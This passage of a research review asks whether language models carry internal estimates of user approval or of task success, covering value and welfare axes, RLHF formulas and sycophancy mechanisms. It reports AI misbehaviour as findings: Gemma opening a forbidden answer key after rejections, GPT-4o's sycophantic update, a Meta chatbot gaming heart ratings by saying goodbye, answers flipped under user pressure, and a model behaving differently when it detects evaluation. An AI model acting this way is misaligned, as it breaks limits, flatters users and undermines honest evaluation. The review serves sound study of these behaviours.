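These results come from one small model, and the critic is a separate network that is given graded attempts, which a deployed model working on a new problem doesn't have. The deployed model's internal estimate could still be better than the ordinary critic's, particularly if the model is larger. But a researcher who reports a clean TD error partway through an answer should first show that the value estimate is accurate at that point.

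### Whose verdict the reward was

In all of this work, the reward depended on correctness rather than anyone's approval. A program checked correctness by comparing a maths result with the reference answer, running code against tests, or verifying that a reply followed an instruction such as a word limit. Xu and colleagues note that they haven't tested their method on open-ended writing, where no such check is available.

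These values could also be described as predictions of approval, with the automatic grader as a kind of audience. Here that amounts to predicting correctness, because the graders were built to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The distinction would matter where a grader makes a mistake, such as rejecting a correct result for its formatting or accepting a wrong one because the test is weak.

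These methods would also work with other rewards. The critic that Manvi and colleagues trained learns what counts as success from labelled examples, and those labels could be a user's ratings instead. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* leaves open whether a model's activations would predict such ratings as well as they predict correctness, and notes that scores from rubrics and AI judges are noisier than right-or-wrong scores.

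## Do internal signals of doing well follow the user's feedback or the task?

Two experiments looked beyond maths problems for a more general internal sign that a model is doing well. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used a game in which a user scores every attempt, and *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) used a maze with no user comments. Both found a direction in the residual stream that is associated with confidence and success on unrelated tasks. On balance, these directions seem to follow the task rather than the user's feedback. But approval and success always coincide in both games, and later work suggests that a user's rejections can shift at least one of the directions.

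### A game with a hidden rule

In Jiang and colleagues' game, a user gives the assistant a paragraph to rewrite so that it satisfies a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The user replies +1 if the new version satisfies the rule and −1 if it doesn't. After a success or five failures, the user sends another paragraph, and the rule stays the same.

The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's activations on 300 finished conversations rather than having it play the game itself. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, scripted the conversations in Qwen's style. Scripting let the researchers choose when the assistant would discover the rule, between the second paragraph and the sixth. From then on, the assistant states the rule correctly in its reasoning and satisfies it on every first try.

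The researchers built the axis from the first paragraph after the discovery. In the paper's example, the user sends "I just ate a sandwich" and the assistant adds a dash followed by "and I absolutely loved it". The value axis v compares the activations on either side of the point where the text satisfies the rule:

v = average over conversations of (mean h after that point − mean h before it)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one token, usually in layer 21. The researchers score any other text by taking the cosine between h and v at each token and averaging the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On 25 rules not used to build the axis, the score separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens with an AUC above 0.95.

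The user hasn't replied to the attempt at this point, so the axis can't be a reaction to that +1, but it could be a prediction of it. The user gives +1 exactly when the text satisfies the rule, so in this game an estimate of approval would be identical to an estimate of success. Jiang and colleagues describe the reward as the user's approval, but they interpret the axis as the model's expectation of succeeding at its task.

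The high AUC also means the signal stays up for the rest of the paragraph. This fits a value estimate, because a prediction error would spike at the dash and then return to zero.

The signal is slightly odd even as a value estimate. The assistant has already announced the right rule, so its chance of a +1 is close to 100% both before and after the dash. The text meets the requirement only at the dash, so the axis may partly represent "this is done" instead of "this will work". It may also partly represent position, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, including in the held-out test. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have introduced spurious components.

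They also checked which words the axis makes more probable when the model's final step converts it directly into tokens. The top 30 include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", which they describe as positive encouragement. But the two highest-ranked phrases mean "other issues" and "omission", so the list doesn't help much in interpreting the axis.

### Maths and code

Tests outside the game are better evidence that the axis is meaningful. Qwen answered 455 questions from the AIME maths competition, and the researchers then asked whether its answer was correct. The axis scored higher on "yes" than on "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, which shows that the axis doesn't simply register agreement with the user. The score over the last ten tokens before Qwen's reply also separated answers Qwen was confident about from the rest,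 with an AUC above 0.75.

For the next test, Qwen wrote ten solutions to each question. In 1,584 of these 4,550 solutions, it backtracked at least once, using a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These solutions had lower scores on average than the others, even at the same distance from the start. The score also dropped sharply just before the backtracking. No user interrupts a solution halfway through, so the drop must come from something in the model's own work. It could still be a drop in expected approval, if the model predicts that a wrong answer will displease somebody.

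The researchers then scored correct solutions to 225 programming problems against spoiled versions of the same code. Correct code scored higher on average in every comparison. The gap was largest when they shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and second largest when they replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect.

That ordering doesn't fit well with the idea that the axis estimates success. Single-letter names make code harder to read, but they don't stop it from working. A grader that runs the code wouldn't penalize them, while a human reviewer probably would. The ordering isn't good evidence that the axis tracks approval either, because the axis might just respond to how ordinary the code looks.

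The researchers also steered Qwen along the axis in layer 21. When steered towards higher value (positive steering), Qwen was more likely to call a partial solution promising and backtracked less. Negative steering had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, positive steering produced shorter code with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), while negative steering produced long, rambling comments.

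Jiang and colleagues attribute the shorter explanations to greater confidence. But comments are written for a reader and don't affect whether a program runs, and a writer who expected a sceptical reader would also add more of them. The task more naturally explains the backtracking results, since a solver should change approach when the current one is failing.

Further training Qwen on worked answers from GSM8K or a set of science questions also raised its score on new questions from the same set, but not on MATH500. We would expect this pattern if the score estimates the model's competence at a task.

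### Rewarded words

The results of training Qwen to prefer arbitrary words are the hardest to explain by correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one item, such as "accordion", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. On average, the copies picked their item on 27% of trials before training and 88% after.

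The researchers then wrote each option into the assistant's reply in turn and measured its score on the axis. Before training, the chosen item scored highest on 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, it scored highest on 36.2%. In ten more copies that learned to *avoid* an item, that item scored lowest on 21.9% of trials before training and 27.3% after.

No item on the list is more correct than the others, so which answer counts as good depends on someone's preference. In that way, this training resembles approval. But a model that nearly always says "accordion" may simply be more confident after saying it. The axis also still ranked some other item highest on almost two-thirds of trials. A good estimate of what the trainer wanted would have agreed with the training much more often.

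The effect also appeared in programming. When the researchers asked 20 of the copies to use their trained word in the names of functions and variables, the code became shorter and had fewer comments, as it did under positive steering. Other words made little difference, and avoided words had the opposite effect. Naming a variable "keyboard" doesn't make a program more likely to work, so if the word acts through the axis, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, past reward can raise the signal without making the task more likely to succeed.

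### A second axis, closer to approval

Training changed a word's score in the assistant's reply but not in the user's list of options. To explore this, Jiang and colleagues built another direction, the boundary axis, from the same game. It compares the whole paragraph in which the assistant discovers the rule with the next one, which follows the user's first +1.

| | Value axis | Boundary axis |
|---|---|---|
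| What it compares | Text before and after the rule is satisfied, in one paragraph | Paragraphs before and after the user's first +1 |
| Trained word ranked highest in the assistant's reply | Rises from 24.1% to 35.9% | Rises |
| Trained word ranked highest in the user's list | Hardly changes (19.3% to 20.2%) | Rises |
| Effect of positive steering on an option in the user's list | Model doesn't pick it more often | Model picks it more often (37.7% to 44.1%) |

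(The first two percentages differ slightly from those above because this analysis used only ten of the trained copies.)

Raising an option's value did not make the model choose it, which suggests that the value axis does not represent how desirable an option is. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is already doing, and that the boundary axis tracks how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

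The boundary axis is therefore the paper's best candidate for a value estimate of approval, and it influences choices. But it comes from comparing paragraphs that differ in more than approval. By the second one, the user has given a +1, and the assistant has also confirmed the rule and stopped guessing, so the axis could equally represent knowing what to do. The steering effect doesn't settle this, because an option can be attractive for reasons unrelated to any user, and the effect is an average over only ten words.

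### Sensitive questions and evaluations

Jiang and colleagues also used the value axis to score about 57,000 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They took each score at the last token before the reply. Some of the lowest-scoring prompts were politically sensitive, such as "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?" The highest-scoring prompts asked the model to extract a particular figure from a text and return it in a fixed format.

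The Taiwan question's low score is consistent with an estimate of either approval or success, because any answer will annoy somebody and there is no agreed answer. But requests for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* and a paragraph about living in Austria also scored near the bottom, and these are unlikely to annoy anyone. In the whole set, extraction tasks made up 33% of the highest-scoring quarter and none of the lowest. The axis therefore seems to reflect mainly how precisely the prompt defines the task.

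The base version of Qwen, which had only been pre-trained, did not show these trends. Jiang and colleagues conclude that post-training creates them. However, they scored the base model with the axis from the post-trained model, which may not fit the base model as well.

Their last experiment involves an audience more directly. Other researchers had trained Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a company that evaluates AI models. They had also trained it to add type hints to its code when it was being evaluated and to leave them out otherwise. Jiang and colleagues built a value axis for the original Nemotron and used it to score both versions on programming questions. Some system prompts mentioned a connection to Wood Labs, and others described ordinary deployment.

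The original model scored the two settings about the same, but the evaluation-aware model scored the Wood Labs prompts about 0.7 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d). Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer criteria for success, such as the need for type hints.

An association with reward could explain the result, and that would be close to approval, since an evaluator is an audience. Clearer criteria explain it just as well, because the training also gave the model a specific thing to do for that evaluator. Training another model with a definite requirement in ordinary deployment and none under evaluation would help separate the two explanations. If that model still scored evaluations higher, clarity could not be the reason.

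### A maze without a user

Han and colleagues trained language models to navigate a maze of emoji. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of evidence for feelings in language models, describes the set-up. Each prompt gives the model's location and the emoji to the north, east, south and west, and the model replies with a direction. One emoji brings a reward, another brings a penalty, and the third marks an ordinary path and carries a small penalty per step. In David Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, the values are +20, −10 and −0.1.

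The researchers chose emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations, so that the training would involve as little as possible besides the reward. As a control, they swapped the rewarded and penalized emoji, and the effects remained.

After training, they averaged the activations for runs that ended on each kind of tile (written a below) and computed a vector for reward and one for punishment:

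v_reward = a_reward − (a_punishment + a_path)/2

v_punishment = a_punishment − (a_reward + a_path)/2

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because of the subtraction. If the three averages were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, the cosine between the vectors would already be −0.5. The cosine in the original study was well below that, at about −0.85. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the path average, which would give +0.5 for an equilateral triangle, and the vectors were still roughly opposite.

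Africa's results are more mixed. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached −0.86, but a 4-billion-parameter one reached −0.54, barely past the triangle's value. A Llama model that never mastered the maze ended at +0.09, so the opposition may appear only in models that learn the task.

Han and colleagues then steered the model with these vectors in settings unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector made the model's statements more negative and its answers less confident. It also caused more backtracking and more refusals of harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The researchers call the direction a functional welfare axis, meaning the model's internal estimate of its own success or failure at what it is trying to do. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

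The vectors had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, and also in models with no post-training. The researchers therefore argue that the maze training used an axis that already existed. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the axis was for. In the text that models learn from, people often get praised when they succeed and criticised when they fail, so pre-training alone could produce an axis that mixes success with approval.

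Still, the maze has no user whose opinion the model could predict. The axis also tracked whether answers to maths and multiple-choice questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence, and nobody was commenting on those answers. These results are the best evidence that a general signal of doing well can follow the task, but they aren't conclusive, because the maze's reward program and the maths graders could also count as audiences.

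Williams points out that other states could produce the same results, such as a belief that a goal has been reached or a portrayal of a character's feelings. The link with emotion is also weak. The maze axis has a cosine of 0.12 with a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions in stories, so the two are almost perpendicular, although the reward and punishment vectors fall on the expected sides.

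Steering along either the value axis or the welfare axis changes confidence and backtracking. The two axes could still be different directions, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

### Thanks and rejection

A signal that follows approval should respond to thanks and criticism even when the quality of the work stays the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that thanking a model raises its "functional wellbeing" and berating it lowers it. The measure comes mostly from asking models to compare two conversations. According to Williams, the researchers gave each of 56 models pairs of transcripts, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then assigned the conversations scores that best explained the choices.

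The scores depend on more than whether the user got what they wanted, and the pleasantness of the subject seems to matter at least as much. Helping with deception or fraud scored −1.13, though the user presumably had no complaints. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34. Writing good news scored +1.09 and writing bad news −0.12, although a user could be equally satisfied with either.

These choices are also answers to a leading question. In 12 of the models, a linear probe on the activations predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted scores did (82.9% against 84.6%), so the activations contain this information before the model is asked. But the models' ratings of single conversations on a seven-point scale correlated with the comparisons at only 0.47 on average. The researchers caution that models may respond this way because of how companies train them (Fortune, 2026).

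Rejection is easier to study because an experimenter can repeat it. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and ordinary requests, then rejected their answers several times, often in words as mild as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated each reply's frustration from 0 to 10. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed high frustration (a score of 5 or more), compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

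Such a large difference between families makes the wording of a reply a poor guide to what a model represents internally. A calm model may represent the user's displeasure just as clearly as Gemma does. Post-training seems to account for much of the difference. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, and post-training then raised it in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues also used DPO with just 280 pairs of replies to cut the share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%.

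*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* links rejection to the welfare axis. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) took readings from a replication of the axis in Gemma 3 27B, alongside other measures, and compared each conversation with a control that had the same task and number of turns. The table shows the judged frustration in Gemma's final reply.

| Setting | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in control |
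|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| Dismissive user who keeps changing the demands | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| User in distress | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The welfare axis also moved towards distress in these settings, and it moved most on ordinary requests, even though those involved fewer rejections than the puzzles. A model can often detect that its answer to an impossible puzzle fails, but the user's feedback may be the only sign that something is wrong with its answer to an ordinary request. The result therefore suggests that user feedback can move the axis without any visible failure at the task.

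It also looks a little like a prediction error, since rejection had the largest effect where the model had most reason to expect approval. In the self-esteem experiments, a thumbs-down also lowered self-esteem most when it came from the friendliest raters. But Jhaveri and colleagues didn't vary how often each user approved, and frustration on the puzzles may have risen less because it was already high in the control.

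Rejection also made Gemma misbehave more often. It took 65% of its opportunities to misbehave after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Opening the key could both solve the puzzle and satisfy the user, so we can't tell from this which of the two was driving the behaviour.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* argues that the welfare axis combines tracking success with overreacting to failure. Jhaveri and colleagues found some evidence that the two can be separated. They trained Gemma on calmly worded solutions and on examples of finding and fixing mistakes. After this training, rejection raised Gemma's frustration by 1.78 points less than before, and the model became slightly better at repairing faulty reasoning. The axis could also include an estimate of the user's displeasure,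 which nobody has yet tried to isolate.

The main difficulty is that a rejection is also evidence about the answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure it is right, and it assumes that users reject 5% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. After one rejection, it should be only about 32% sure:

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A signal that tracked only correctness would therefore fall steeply without representing the user's feelings. This could explain why the welfare axis falls on ordinary requests.

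The two explanations predict different results when the model is certain of its answer. If it starts 99.99% sure that the capital of France is Paris, the same calculation leaves it 99.8% sure after a rejection, so an estimate of correctness should hardly move, while an estimate of approval should drop. Soligo and colleagues included this question in their tests, but in that test they rated the wording of the replies. Reading the value, boundary and welfare axes while a user rejects answers like "Paris" would be a simple first step towards separating approval from success.

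## Does training on human approval leave an estimate of approval inside the model?

In the experiments above, approval and success nearly always went together. Training on people's judgements rewards approval, so the two can diverge. Developers build explicit estimates of approval for this training, but in separate networks that users never talk to. The released model keeps the preferences that training gave it. Nobody has shown that it also contains an estimate of how its audience will react, and simpler habits could explain most of what researchers have found inside sycophantic models.

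### From comparisons to a prediction error

RLHF starts with a rater who reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to predict such picks. This is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single score r. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training, derives the standard formula from a 1952 model of preferences by Bradley and Terry:

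P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability P of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log P for the answers that raters chose. The formula doesn't include correctness, so if raters prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the confident ones get higher scores.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any prediction. Comparisons therefore show which answer people prefer, but not whether they like either of them.

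The training program next has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to favour high scores. In PPO, a critic also estimates the final score at every token. The program uses these estimates to compute the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, gives it as

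A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the TD error. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a poem, and the critic predicts that the answer will score 2. The answer opens with the criticism that the second verse doesn't work, and the critic's estimate falls to 1.2. RLHF normally uses γ = 1, and no reward arrives before the answer ends, so the advantage of that opening is −0.8 and training makes it less likely. If the estimate stays at 1.2 and the finished answer scores 2.5, the final TD error is +1.3.

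These are approval-prediction errors, with two qualifications. The critic predicts the reward model's score, which is a prediction of what people would prefer. PPO also usually subtracts from that score a penalty for diverging from the original model, so the critic's estimate mixes approval with that penalty.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with the average score of several answers to the same prompt:

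A_i = (r_i − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it produces one error per answer rather than one per token. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how far apart the scores are. If four answers score 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the best one has an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 10.

The trainer does both calculations outside the deployed model, and training a separate critic changes only the critic's own weights. In some game-playing systems, the critic shares layers with the policy, so training the critic pushes value information into layers the policy uses.

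### Training on users' own reactions

Unlike paid raters, who follow guidelines, ordinary users click on whatever pleases them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave users' clicks more influence. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

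The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Because OpenAI also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data, it's unclear how much the ratings reward contributed.

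*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model called P[Love] to predict whether a user would mark a chatbot's message with a heart. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users.

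The researchers then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama that differed only in the weight given to P[Love] alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per copy, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, compared with a weight of zero. The tone became more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on P[Love], the model also started ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, so saying goodbye is an easy way to raise the score.

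P[Love] is an estimate of approval. It predicts an absolute level of approval, which comparisons between answers can't supply, although the extra hearts in its training data would make its raw probabilities too high. But P[Love] is a separate 8-billion-parameter network. The large model learned from the best-scoring of four candidate answers, without a critic. It could earn more hearts just by saying goodbye more often, which doesn't require an estimate of how anybody will respond.

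Other methods learn from what users write next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. They show the language model the user's follow-up message o and recompute the probability of each token yᵢ in its earlier answer:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here x is the conversation before the answer. In one example, a user asks for only a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 60% to 10%, the comma's advantage is log(1/6) ≈ −1.8, and training makes the comma less likely. When the next message is about something else, the advantages are close to zero.

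The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations, most of them between users and older models. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The method adapts faster to a single user. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller Qwen beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges.

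Under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. That term depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so it isn't an expectation formed beforehand, although the formula resembles a reward minus a value estimate.

The method also doesn't ask the model to anticipate anything. Pure prediction would give the advantage the wrong sign, because complaints about wordiness usually follow wordy answers. A model that only inferred what came before the complaint would therefore assign the wordy answer a higher probability. The method works because the prompt tells the model to use the future message as guidance. Training then stores the corrected behaviour, which needn't include a forecast of the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could teach a model to be evasive or misleading in the same way.

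In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use users' follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers. They also train with a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account. The estimate of approval is again in the reward model, but it is closer to the approval of one particular person.

### What the trained policy encodes

There is an argument that training on approval must leave something behind. For the idealised learner that Xu and colleagues used to motivate their search for value neurons,

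log π(a|s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / τ

If the reward is approval, the right-hand side is an action's approval advantage divided by τ, the amount of randomness. The model's word choices would then encode how much each option pleases the audience compared with the average.

RLHF differs slightly because it penalises departures from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that such training would ideally produce:

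π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here y is a whole answer to the prompt x, β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] = β[r(x,y) − V(x)], where V(x) = log Z(x) / β

V(x) is a kind of average reward over the original model's answers, tilted towards the better ones.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the rest of the time. Agreeing has a reward of 1, correcting has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Then Z = 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.515 and V = 0.416. The trained model agrees 53.8% of the time and corrects the user 46.2%. The log ratios of the trained to the original probabilities are log(0.538/0.3) = 0.584 for agreeing and log(0.462/0.7) = −0.416 for correcting, which equal 1 − V and 0 − V. Anyone who has both models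 can therefore recover the advantage of an answer from the output probabilities alone.

The trained model need not compute the advantage as a separate quantity. The equation can be made to fit any pair of models that give every answer a nonzero probability, because we can always define r as the logarithm of the ratio divided by β. A model with a fixed habit of opening with a compliment would satisfy it as exactly as one that predicted how each user would feel about the compliment.

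The policy contains only differences between values, so a model could learn to favor agreement without estimating whether the user will be pleased. Without that estimate, it can't compute a prediction error.

Shapira and colleagues show how much sycophancy can grow without any such estimate. If the original model agrees with probability p, training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

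where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.718 / 1.515 = 0.238, the rise from 30% to 53.8%. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rise would be just 1.7 percentage points. A modest bias among raters therefore matters most where the model was already unsure. Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect, so the analysis also applies to the kind of selection that Meta used.

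The formula assumes ideal training, but in the computational experiments gaps of this kind were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. A rise in sycophancy after training, as with GPT-4o, is therefore weak evidence that the model estimates approval, and better evidence has to come from its activations.

### When the user states an answer

Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery aimed at the user, is a natural place to look for an estimate of approval, because a sycophantic model may abandon an answer it would otherwise get right.

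Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced one way this happens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and incorrectly with it. As a control, they swapped the labels of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding user pressure.

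They then copied the last token's activations from the plain prompt into each of the other two prompts, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer returned. With swapped labels, copying had almost no effect until layer 17, so that is where the model retrieves its answer. With a stated opinion, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and it biases that retrieval.

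Most of the opinion signal came from a few attention heads, the units in an attention layer that move information between tokens. Replacing the output of four heads with their output on the plain prompt cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 44 points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B had the same two stages, but in them more heads carried the opinion.

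The researchers repeated the search with other ways of influencing the model. The table compares the early heads that mattered in each case with those in the original test.

| What the user does | Correlation of the heads' effects | Heads shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer to an open trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
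| Describes the wrong answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Only expresses doubt ("Are you sure?") | 0.27 | 4 |

The third row rules out simple copying of words. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's preferred option. When the researchers transplanted these heads' outputs into an unrelated question, the effect was only about a fifth as large as for the heads that retrieve answers.

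This is still copying in a broader sense, because the model adopts an answer that somebody has put forward. The mechanism doesn't require a prediction of the user's reaction. The comparison with the base model also supports this reading. The base model's misleading prompt had no user, only the statement "The answer is (B)," yet seven of the base model's ten most important early heads were also in the instruction-tuned model's top ten. In ordinary text, a stated answer is often the right one, so using it helps a model predict the next word.

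Post-training raised the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed (0.117 and 0.118). Rewards that favour agreement could produce this increase by strengthening existing heads, but Chen and colleagues didn't test which part of post-training was responsible. They also measured only the choice of answer, so they could have missed an estimate of approval that affects the tone of a reply.

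### When the user only objects

A user who asks "Are you sure?" challenges the model's answer without suggesting another. Several of the attention heads specific to this kind of objection strongly encoded the model's original correct answer after the user objected, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. The objection flipped Llama's answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral's on 10.7% and Gemma's on 0.8%.

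Llama might give in because it predicts displeasure, because it infers that its answer was probably wrong, or because it learned a habit from conversations in which an objection usually comes before a correction. Questions of opinion help distinguish these explanations because they have no correct answer.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which the assistant first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that didn't, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation.

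| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

(The first four rows give AUC, where 0.5 is chance.)

A single estimate of the user's displeasure should look much the same in both cases. Gemma's results fit that idea and Llama's don't. But the probes read the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had already given in or held firm, so they may only be detecting a concession in the text.

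Steering acts while the model is still writing. In Gemma, vectors from either kind of conversation worked about equally well, and moved the rate of conceding between 63% and 82%. In Llama, the matching vector shifted the rate by 22 points for facts and 59 for opinions. The other vector shifted it by only 11 and 19. Gemma may therefore have one direction for conceding, whatever the reason. One possible reason is the reaction it expects from the user, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other reasons.

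### Agreement and praise

Flattery is harder to explain as copying, because most users don't praise themselves first. If a model agrees with users and flatters them because of a single internal estimate of how much they will approve, raising that estimate should increase both behaviors.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions in models' activations for three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and facts that the models had been shown to get right. To find each direction, they subtracted the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

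In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model endorse more false claims but hardly changed how often it praised the user. Adding the praise direction had little effect on agreement. Adding these directions had similar effects in a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model.

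This counts against a single late-layer direction that controls how much the model pleases the user. It doesn't rule out a common cause in earlier layers, because steering along the praise direction acts downstream of any such cause. The split between the two kinds of agreement is also ambiguous, because they differ in whether the user's claim is true. Their directions could therefore diverge because the model represents truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the directions relate to honesty.

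A model can also learn to praise people without predicting their approval. If raters or users reward compliments, training can make compliments more common, the same way it taught Meta's model to say goodbye.

### Three motives for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (July 2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, distinguish agreeing to win approval, agreeing to avoid conflict, and agreeing out of warmth. They put Google's Gemma-2 in 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each under four system prompts, one for each motive and one neutral. They then subtracted the activations under the neutral prompt from those under each motive prompt.

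From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the motive with 100% accuracy. A language model that saw only the replies picked the right category 57.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that distinct internal modes underlie similar behaviour.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the system prompt supplied the motive, and any trace of those instructions inside the model would let a probe tell the motives apart. The researchers also tried situations without these personas, and probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. But their scheme ties approval-seeking to flattery and status, and conflict-avoidance to the risk of a dispute, so a probe could succeed by recognising the type of situation without detecting why the model agrees.

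The interventions gave mixed results. Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict-avoidance. Removing the directions from a run with the persona changed the output by less than 7%, so the model didn't depend on them. The three motives also shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads.

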